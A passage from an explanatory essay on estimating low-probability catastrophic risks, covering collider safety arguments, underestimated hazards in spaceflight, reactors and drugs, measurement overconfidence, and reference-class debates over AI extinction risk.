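Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues praise the structure of Giddings and Mangano's paper, because a black-hole disaster would require every layer of its argument to fail. If three arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

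The words "for unrelated reasons" matter because arguments can share a mistake. Kent warned that the theoretical arguments about RHIC and the evidence from space were not independent, since physicists had used theory to interpret the evidence. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three arguments rested on the same mistake, the chance that they would all fail would be at least 1 in 1,000, and adding more arguments that shared the mistake would not lower it. The last layer of the black-hole case is less exposed to this problem than most, because it relies on well-tested physics at large scales and assumes that the theory of evaporation is wrong. The analysis still had to be redone for a bigger machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) did this for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and considered several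 ways of producing black holes in space that earlier work had left out.

Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's risks needed examination beyond its safety report. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of it destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it.

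### Would the formula forbid dropping a pencil?

Ord and colleagues, answering one of several objections to their method, point out that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a very low risk estimate than to lower it. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The reverse holds for an estimate that an event is nearly certain, while an estimate in the middle of the scale is as likely to move up as down.

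Another objection is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the method would seem to rule out every action. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way a pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. Defenders of the LHC similarly joked to its critics that quantum mechanics gives almost anything some tiny probability, so the collider might also produce dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had described a particular process by which the collider might do harm. Similarly, the remote possibility that a cigarette will turn into dynamite has no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer.

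The reply about the pencil seems right, but it also limits how people can use the formula. As in the geoengineering decision, people who appeal to effects that nobody can describe need some reason to think the dangers are greater on one side.

Ord and colleagues' own argument may be flawed, so their method applies to it too. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their example would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. The risk would fall to two in a billion only if a reader were about 99.9 percent sure that Ord and colleagues were wrong.

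### If the argument is flawed, how likely is disaster?

Most of the increase in Ord and colleagues' example comes from a number that nobody has measured, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. With the same one-in-a-billion estimate and one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the total risk is one in ten thousand if a flaw would mean a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but only two in a billion if it would mean a one-in-a-million chance. They admit that we have very little idea what the probability of disaster given a flaw should be for the LHC.

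A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to think something is safe, but it doesn't make the thing dangerous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about RHIC. Certain odd properties would keep the evidence from the Moon and stars from applying to strangelets, but those properties would not make the collider any more likely to produce dangerous ones. At Castle Bravo, however, the designers' mistake was itself the source of the danger, because what they had left out released energy.

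One way to constrain this estimate is therefore to set the safety argument aside and ask what the remaining evidence supports. If someone gave each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster a one in ten chance and treated them as independent, they would estimate the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. That is well below 0.15 percent, the ceiling that Ord and colleagues thought too bold to assume. But that ceiling depends on accepting 1,000 expected deaths. If society would accept only one, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument would have to be below about 1.5 in a million, and the 1 in 10,000 estimate would be far too high.

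Critics can also record what kinds of flaws they find. Ord and colleagues recommend setting up one team to make the case for safety and another to attack it, as does Kent. Suppose the second team found 40 real mistakes in a set of safety arguments, and correcting them raised the estimated danger in only two cases. This would be some evidence that most flaws are harmless, although the rare exceptions might be very harmful. Where accidents are common enough to count, analysts can compare predicted rates with actual ones.

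### What the formula does to estimates of AI risk

These checks matter more for AI than for colliders. Advanced AI has no natural track record comparable to billions of years of cosmic ray collisions, and no theory of how it behaves is as well tested as the physics behind the LHC reports. Arguments about AI, whether reassuring or alarming, should therefore get a larger allowance for error.

Suppose a critic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a million, arguing that people will always be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. If there is a 10 percent chance that this argument is wrong, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is about one in a thousand. To keep the estimate near one in a million, the critic would have to be almost certain that the argument was right, or believe that catastrophe was extremely unlikely even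 if it was wrong.

The formula also lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of doom. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) distinguishes the confidence a model gives from the confidence someone should have after allowing for mistakes in the model. Alexander imagines election forecasters whose model gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If there were a 1 percent chance that the model was worthless, and the election would then be a coin toss, the incumbent's chance of losing would rise from less than one in a billion to about 1 in 200.

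Suppose someone argues that advanced AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The argument has five steps, each with about a 90 percent chance of being right, so the chance that the whole argument is sound is about 60 percent. If it is sound, the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent. If it is flawed, other considerations still give a 10 percent chance. The total is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.57 + 0.04, or 61 percent. Even if catastrophe were certain whenever the argument was sound, the total would rise only to 64 percent. To stay at 95 percent with this much doubt, the person would have to think that catastrophe was about 95 percent likely even if the argument was wrong, and then the prediction wouldn't depend on the argument.

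A pessimist may answer that one flawed argument hardly matters because there are many separate routes to disaster. That can be a good answer, but only if the arguments for those routes are independent, which is the test Kent applied to the physicists. If every route depends on the assumption that advanced systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, a mistake about that assumption would weaken all of them.

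People who multiply the probabilities of a list of steps can easily forget to include the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2070 this way, and notes that the result is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. It also warns that splitting an argument into more steps can lower the total merely because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, while using too few steps can hide how many things have to be true. Its author's overall estimate in May 2022 was above 10 percent.

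Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats a possible flaw in much the same way. He identifies a view about objective moral truth that, if correct, would defeat the standard argument for AI risk. He concludes that this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe without reducing it to zero, and he estimates that probability at around 10 percent over the next hundred years. A nonzero probability is a weak conclusion by itself, as the pencil example shows, so his case depends mostly on the 10 percent estimate.

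An estimate like that changes little when people allow for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. In the invented figures below, each argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and the risk is 5 percent if it isn't.

| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 99 percent | About 80 percent |

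In every row, the estimate moves one-fifth of the way towards 5 percent. The tiny estimate becomes about ten thousand times larger, and the chance of survival implied by the near-certain estimate becomes twenty times as large. The 10 percent estimate barely moves, because it was already close to the 5 percent that people would believe without the argument. It would change more if that second figure were much higher. At 50 percent, for example, the 10 percent estimate would become 18 percent.

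*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that objections to acting on tiny probabilities of enormous harm have little relevance to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, much of the disagreement is about estimates that the formula barely changes. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 2 percent can both accept everything in *Probing the Improbable* and still disagree almost as much as before.

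## How often have engineers and scientists missed serious hazards?

Many fields have records of systems that ran long enough to test earlier estimates of their danger. In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues used such records to work out how much risk assessments tend to leave out. They concluded that for a complex system with little or no operating experience, hazards that assessors don't know about or underrate typically add about four times as much risk as the hazards they have assessed, which would make the true risk about five times the calculated one.

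Their evidence comes mainly from the Space Shuttle, other rockets and nuclear reactors. They had to calculate the excess differently in each case, and some of the results are much more reliable than others.

### The Space Shuttle

In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgment to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another firm, which made more use of data, estimated it at about 1 in 35. NASA did not produce its own probabilistic risk assessment until 1995. Such an assessment lists accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and combines them into a total. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, the agency had used mathematical risk analysis in the Apollo programme, dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without it.

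*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reassessed the programme using NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents. The model put the risk for the first flight at about 1 in 12. According to a news report reposted by collectSPACE, NASA's hindsight figure for the sixteen flights up to and including *Challenger*'s last was 1 in 10.

Benjamin then edited the model to use present-day values for the chances of losing a shuttle to debris during ascent and to a failure of the solid rocket motors. This represented what assessors would have believed if neither accident had happened. The original model gave about five times the risk of the edited one before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, and about three times the risk before the 87th.

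The estimate that turned out to be five times too low came from a model that someone edited knowing how both accidents had happened, so it isn't an estimate anyone actually made. The edit also assumes that early assessors would have rated both dangers as low as NASA did after years of fixing them. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the real estimate from 1983 was better than the edited model's, at about 3.5 times too low, and the one from 1982 was worse, at between 100 and 1,000 times too low.

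The flights alone can't confirm the higher figure. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss was 0.9²⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.8 percent. If it was 1 in 50, the chance was 0.98²⁴ × 0.02, or about 1.2 percent. The record up to *Challenger* therefore fits the lower figure slightly better. The case for the higher one depends on what engineers later learned about seals, foam and other parts. That is real evidence, but the fivefold difference between the figures is only as reliable as the model used to calculate the risk from it.

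### New rockets

The launch record takes less modelling to interpret. Early flights failed about four times as often as flights in general. Among the first five launches of each of fifteen systems, 21 of 75 failed, compared with 251 of 3,665 launches overall.

The ratio compares early flights with the long-run average, not with anyone's prediction. Most of the programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment, and an engineer who privately expected a quarter of the early launches to fail would not have been surprised. The long-run average also gives more weight to successful designs, because rockets that keep failing fly less often. One Russian family, Soyuz and Molniya, accounted for 1,573 of the 3,665 launches. But reliability clearly improved within single programmes too. The American Atlas failed on 10 of its first 19 launches and on 39 of 297 overall.

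Benjamin and colleagues in effect estimated a rocket's risk from known hazards by extending the slow improvement of its later years back to the first launch. They counted the remaining risk as unknown or underappreciated. By this method, the total early risk was about ten times the known part for Soyuz and Molniya, three times for Atlas, and no larger than the known part for the American Delta. Delta's engineers had started from Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. The contrast is plausible, but the method assumes that any steep early improvement came from surprises, and crews learning to handle known problems would produce the same curve.

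### Nuclear reactors

Of the three records, only the one for reactors tests a prediction published beforehand. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full and detailed assessment of its kind, estimated the risk of a core melt at an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction, so Benjamin and colleagues say the actual rate was between four and ten times the predicted one.

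At the predicted rate, the expected number of core melts worldwide by 2012 was about 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4 percent. The prediction was probably too low, but three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below the prediction to nearly twelve times it. Of the three accidents, only Three Mile Island involved an American reactor of the kind the 1975 study covered.

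Even the number of accidents is debatable. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events, depending on whether the damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately, and five would raise the excess to between six and seven. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses a list of accidents reconstructed from published literature, because no authoritative and complete public record exists. Including less severe accidents increases the sample size. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) does this with a database more than three times as large as those of studies limited to accidents with an official severity rating.

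Benjamin and colleagues also sort the three accidents by cause. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the 1975 study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. They class Fukushima as a known risk. They suggest the 1975 study was about right on the hazards it included, since one accident from a known hazard in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted 1 in 20,000.

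That conclusion depends entirely on how Fukushima is classified. The authors acknowledge that some people would call it an underappreciated risk, and reply that a single accident could be bad luck. It could also mean that the risk was underestimated. If Fukushima is counted as an underappreciated risk, the properly assessed hazards have caused no core melts, which would happen almost half the time if the 1975 prediction were right. The record is too short to show whether the study got the known hazards right. The overall factor of four is the same under either classification.

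The 1975 Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that its list of accidents might be incomplete. Its summary includes the question of how anyone could know that the analysis covered all accidents. Later experience did reveal omissions. In an assessment of five American plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported types of failure that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps, but also new ways for operators to recover before an accident ran its course.

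### When experience helps

In the rocket data, the total risk of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar rate for the Shuttle, Atlas, and Soyuz/Molniya. They attribute it to the policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

Successful flights did little by themselves to make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that its risk changed in steps, which a smooth curve can hide. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody dealt with the main sources of danger. It fell by about 40 percent after the redesign that followed *Challenger*. Later, for an unrelated reason, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank. Far more debris began to hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. After *Columbia*, it fell by about 35 percent.

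Reactors offer weaker evidence of learning. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting looked for learning effects in the timing of all known accidents. A summary of their results reports few or none, depending on the database. Two of the three core melts came within the first 4,000 of 15,080 reactor-years, but if the rate had been constant, at least two of three would fall that early about 17 percent of the time.

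Benjamin and colleagues link a large excess to complicated connections between parts of a system, new technology, and designs scaled up beyond what their makers understand. They also blame managers who give cost or schedule the same priority as safety, rigid hierarchies, responsibility split among suppliers without enough oversight, and above all time pressure. The Soyuz and Molniya family, which the Soviet Union developed under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War, has the largest excess. Delta used proven technology and has none. These conditions are plausible, and accident investigators had already named several of them. But the numbers connecting them to the size of the excess come from about four space programmes, and Benjamin and colleagues knew how each had turned out before they described its conditions, so the margins they suggest adding to calculated risks are best read as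 informed judgments.

### Unknown or merely underrated?

The study combines unknown and underappreciated risks, which people overlook when they quote its ratios as proof of unknown unknowns. The two entries Benjamin edited in the Shuttle model were the hazards behind *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Both hazards were known but underrated, so the factor of five measures only underrating.

The paper also explains why the Shuttle's surprises were of this kind. The launch vehicle drew heavily on the older Titan rocket, and NASA extensively tested the new features, such as the heat-protective tiles, before anyone flew. The paper argues that this had removed most of the truly unknown hazards by the first flight. A technology without such predecessors might have more of them, but we can't estimate how many from the Shuttle.

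The reactor accidents are harder to classify, because analysts can know about a hazard and still leave it out of their model. Analysts in the 1970s knew that operators sometimes make mistakes, but left much of this out because they had no good way to quantify it. Analysts also sometimes left hazards out deliberately. Everyone involved in NASA's 1995 shuttle assessment knew about orbital debris, but according to the National Academies, the assessment did not cover debris or meteoroids. It put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 131 per flight. Including the most debris risk that NASA's guideline permitted raised the figure to 1 in 84.

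These ratios support the claim that official risk figures for new and complex systems are often several times too low, and that someone may already hold the evidence. "Unknown unknowns" is therefore a misleading name for what they measure. An organisation can start looking for such evidence by asking which of its own anomaly reports people have stopped worrying about.

### Dangers that appeared after drugs were approved

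Medicine has a much larger record. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so rare or slow harms often appear only once a drug is in wide use. The Hospitalist reported on a study by Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues, which covered all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them until February 2017. Of these, 71 (32 percent) had a serious safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, an official safety communication, or a new or stronger boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The median time from approval to the first event was about four years.

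The rate depends heavily on what counts as a surprise. When *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* counted any new entry in the warnings section of the label, 35 of 37 cancer drugs had one. By contrast, *How safe are new drugs?* found that of 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, manufacturers or regulators withdrew 19 for safety reasons, or 3.6 percent. Only three of the 222 American drugs left the market. Although these studies covered different drugs over different periods, they show that new drugs commonly turn out to have dangers their first labels didn't mention, but rarely ones bad enough to end their use. Without saying how serious the surprises were, someone could quote a rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 95 percent.

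Drug labels also offer a rough way to separate unknown hazards from underrated ones. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, studied 83 antibody drugs that had been on the market for a combined 562 years. Nineteen specific boxed warnings appeared after approval. In 14 cases, an earlier label had carried a milder warning about the same danger, and in five it had not. One of the five was for natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease. Some patients who took it developed a rare and often fatal brain infection that doctors had not seen antibody treatment cause before. Since then, every other antibody drug that received a boxed warning for this infection after approval has had a milder warning first, where the researchers could check.

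At a ratio of 14 to five, underrating seems to be the more common failure here too, though the true margin is probably smaller. The study looked for a warning on any earlier label, and some of those warnings may have been added after approval, so the dangers may not have been known when the drugs went on sale. The study also left out three antibody drugs that had left the market over safety concerns, which may have been among the worst surprises.

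### Measurements outside their stated ranges

Scientists publish a margin of uncertainty with their measurements of physical quantities, so others can later check how often the margin was too small. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68 percent of measurements should fall within one standard uncertainty of the true value, and about 95 percent within two.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002), a chapter based on their 1986 work, describes several failures. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In particle physics, six measurements of one quantity agreed reasonably well until 1973, when more accurate ones began to differ from their average by about seven standard deviations. To measure how common such failures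 were, Henrion and Fischhoff calculated a "surprise index", the share of newer and more precise results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value. This share should be about 2 percent.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) extended this kind of test to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured independently at least five times. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. If one team reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, for example, the difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the results differ by four combined uncertainties. The table shows how often pairs differed by more than a given number of combined uncertainties.

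| | More than 2 uncertainties | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the normal curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Moderate disagreements between measurements of the physical constants were about five times as common as the stated uncertainties implied, and extreme ones were more than 100,000 times as common. Stated confidence was therefore least reliable where it was highest, as we would expect from Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed reasoning. The data on constants cover only seven quantities, and part of the excess comes from the gravitational constant, which is notoriously difficult to measure, but the other rows each cover hundreds of quantities.

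Some of these errors had causes that nobody had imagined. During the first five years of CERN's LEP collider, physicists measuring a particle's mass did not realise that local electric trains were affecting their results. Current was leaking from the railway line through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnets. Other errors were ordinary mistakes, such as one laboratory's report of about 139,352 units of radioactivity in a water sample whose true value was about 31. Few of the errors endangered anyone, and Bailey's method counts both kinds, so it measures overconfidence in general.

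It probably also undercounts them, because two measurements can agree and both be wrong. *Escape from Zanzibar* describes measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 that agreed on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Researchers also check a result more carefully when it contradicts earlier ones, and may never publish it.

Unlike the rocket engineers, the scientists as a group did not clearly improve. In most fields, leaving out measurements from before 2000 made little difference to how often extreme disagreements occurred. Bailey's explanation is that each gain in precision makes smaller unknown effects matter, so people working at the frontier keep meeting new ones. Leading national laboratories reduced extreme disagreements in basic physical standards by sharing methods and regularly comparing results, but they did much worse in chemical analysis. Together with the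 rocket record, this suggests that surprises become rarer when people repeat nearly the same task and correct what went wrong, but keep coming when each attempt goes beyond the last.

### Uneventful projects

A list of famous disasters, such as *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the drugs that hurt patients, will always seem to show that experts miss hazards, because few people remember the bridges, vaccines and power stations whose designers assessed the dangers correctly. Suppose the designers of twenty new technologies each estimate a 5 percent chance of disaster, and all of them are right. On average, one of the technologies will end in disaster. Someone who studies only that one will find that its designers called disaster unlikely, and may not realize that their estimate was correct.

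The NASA study is partly open to this objection. In the 2014 conference version, Benjamin and colleagues say that they looked at programmes with "a history of catastrophic accidents and/or near misses", so a programme whose assessors were right and that never had an accident was less likely to be included. They also mention four space programmes that cost 3 to 4.6 times their original estimates, but they chose these as examples of large overruns, so the four cases don't show how often overruns happen. Their other source on costs, an analysis of 34 NASA missions, is better evidence because it covered missions of every size.

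Records can also omit surprises, because operators may not report accidents and regulators may not publish them. Rose and Sweeting ask whether the nuclear accidents we know about form a random sample, which nobody can assume without a complete list. The drug studies instead miss the system's successes. If trials reveal a serious danger in time, the drug never reaches the market, so it doesn't appear in any count of drugs that went wrong after approval.

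To measure how often projects meet a serious surprise, researchers need a complete set of projects, such as every drug approved in a given decade, chosen without regard to how they turned out. They also need to follow all of them for long enough and decide beforehand what counts as serious. To measure what share of hazards experts miss, they need a count of hazards instead, including the ones experts caught. A design team that finds 99 serious dangers and overlooks one has missed only 1 percent of them, but its project still counts as one that had a surprise. Judging how far to trust a warning also requires counting the warnings that came to nothing.

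## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Past surprises and false alarms are evidence about AI only if AI resembles the cases in which they occurred. Rockets, reactors and new drugs all differ from advanced AI, and they surprised their makers at very different rates.

Suppose a chef is about to open a restaurant and a bank wants to know how likely the restaurant is to close within a year. Of the last 100 restaurants to open in the town, 30 closed that quickly. Of the 12 that opened on the same street, eight did. The chef has opened five restaurants elsewhere, and none of them closed. The bank could put the risk at 30 percent, 67 percent or zero. The best comparison would be with other restaurants this chef has opened on this street, but there are none.

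The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference-class problem. To estimate a probability, people compare a new case with a set of past cases, called a reference class. A bank with records of 50,000 restaurants could check which class predicts closures best. People arguing over whether AI will cause human extinction cannot make such a check, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

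### Nobody foresaw what printing would do

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, compares AI with fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. It made the scientific revolution possible, but it also helped to bring about religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Lenin.
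2. Nobody is any better placed to predict the longer-term effects of AI, whether they are pessimists or run AI companies.
3. Elaborate arguments about the future create an illusion of predictability. They also push people towards pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to see how a changed society would hold together.
4. The right response is therefore "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

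A worried monk in 1450 could easily have imagined printed heresies starting a war, but would have found it much harder to imagine scientific journals and cheap textbooks. Detailed worries can therefore accumulate and make people too pessimistic, even when good outcomes are just as likely.

Cowen expects a great deal of disruption, and he has funded work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also has reasons beyond agnosticism for going ahead. He thinks the stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China may take the lead if America waits. The summary of a later interview, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), also includes the complaint that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from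 certain.

### The alien starship

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023); "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was about to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

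Alexander then considers two better versions of Cowen's argument and rejects both. In the first, extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred things AI might lead to, so its chance is 1 percent. He applies the same reasoning to the alien ship. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium, or they might be long dead. By listing more harmless possibilities, anyone could make their estimate of the danger as small as they liked without learning anything about the ship. In the second version, a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

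Someone defending Cowen could point out that humanity has survived all of the roughly one hundred big inventions since people began farming, which gives a base rate of extinction of about 0 percent. Alexander responds with a different comparison. He suggests that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. AI is an invention, but if it becomes more capable than people it will also be something like a successor, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer the comparison with inventions.

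The rival class is a good counterexample but would be a bad basis for an estimate. Alexander doesn't use it as one, and he puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. The dozen cases all come from one branch of the evolutionary tree, and their number depends on how anthropologists sort fossils into species. Some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones instead of being killed off by them. None of the older species designed its successor or could test it first.

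Both writers leave gaps in their arguments. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without saying whether he means 1 percent or 10. He also forecasts that the good from AI will outweigh the bad, but if nobody can foresee AI's effects, he can't know this unless he relies on how earlier technologies turned out. That would be a base-rate argument, and he would have to defend his choice of past cases to compare AI with.

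Alexander doesn't answer the claim that long arguments breed pessimism. Nor does he answer the claim that standing still isn't an option, on which much of Cowen's conclusion depends. He doesn't explain in this essay how he reached 33 percent. He holds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. That rule is open to his own objection to counting scenarios, since "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50 percent chance. He could reply that nobody is totally uncertain about AI. That seems right, but then the estimate has to come from what people know about AI rather than from their uncertainty.

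### One rule, four answers

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to turn a count of past cases into a probability, known as the rule of succession. If something has happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace started by treating every possible long-run rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally plausible. He then weighted each rate by how probable the record would be at that rate, and took the average. If the event has never happened in *n* cases, the probability of that record at a rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The weighted average is ∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿd*p* divided by ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿd*p*, with *p* running from 0 to 1, which comes to 1/(*n* + 2). The effect is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, so the estimate from a short record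 is never 0 or 100 percent.

The table applies the rule to Alexander's two round numbers and to two more classes, one of them with an invented count.

| Reference class | Past cases | Cases that ended in extinction | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102, about 1 percent |
| Inventions that could have killed most people | 4 | 0 | 1/6, about 17 percent |
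| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 13/14, about 93 percent |
| AI systems more capable than people at everything | 0 | 0 | 1/2, or 50 percent |

Four people could agree on every fact in this table and still give estimates ranging from 1 percent to 93 percent. Nothing went wrong in the four cases behind the 17 percent estimate, which is higher than the 1 percent only because the record is shorter. The 50 percent estimate is just Laplace's starting assumption and reflects no evidence.

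The estimate also depends on how people divide up the cases. Splitting the hundred inventions into 10,000 smaller ones would make it 1 in 10,002, and the rule provides no way to decide whether electricity is one invention or fifty. The zeros in the table are also less reassuring than they look, because nobody would have survived to list an invention that killed everybody. The same problem applies to the Earth's long survival in the collider debate.

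Laplace's rule assumes that the same underlying probability applied in every past case. That is reasonable for someone predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping, because one December is much like another. *Inside/Outside View*, a page on a rationality website, points out that the invention of the Internet has far less in common with the invention of agriculture than one December has with another. If one person compares the Internet with agriculture and another compares it with television, they have no way to settle which comparison is better and can only stop arguing.

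### What people mean by the "outside view"

Psychologists who study forecasting use "taking the outside view" to mean setting aside the details of a project and looking at how similar projects, called its reference class, turned out. Good forecasters do this often, which gives the phrase some authority. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that people now use the phrase to justify methods that haven't earned that authority. He lists extending a trend, deferring to experts, guessing how much to correct for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly guesses that only a fifth of the people who use the phrase have a reference class in mind.

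Kokotajlo thinks the outside view works best when there are many past cases of the same thing. He quotes someone who said that any attempt to understand AI's takeoff to superhuman ability must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen one, and he thinks this is exactly backwards. When the cases are few and only loosely similar, he says, people should call the comparison an analogy. By that standard, the comparisons with printing and *Homo erectus* are both analogies. Analogies can suggest what to look for, but an exact percentage taken from one is misleading.

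He wants people to name the method they are using, so that others can ask for the data if it is a reference class, or discount it if it is a feeling that the idea is weird. He does not object to reference classes themselves, or to most of the other methods on his list.

### How often do warnings prove false?

People who aren't worried about AI often use past warnings as their reference class instead of past inventions. They argue that experts and activists have raised many alarms that came to nothing, so this one probably will too. The argument depends on a count of warnings, and the closest thing to one comes from health and environmental regulation.

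Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes the method. The researchers found the cases by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then compared each case with scientific reviews. They accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

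| How they sorted the 88 cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

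Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", and that fear of them should not stop regulators from taking precautions. Four of the 88 warnings were false positives, but only 28 had come true, so the list doesn't show that 95 percent of warnings come true. It also isn't a sample of warnings in general, because it came from critics looking for mistakes and leaves out warnings that nobody disputes.

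The requirement that regulators had acted makes sense for a study of regulation. But it excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, a false alarm that led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Judging how far to trust a warning requires counting such alarms too.

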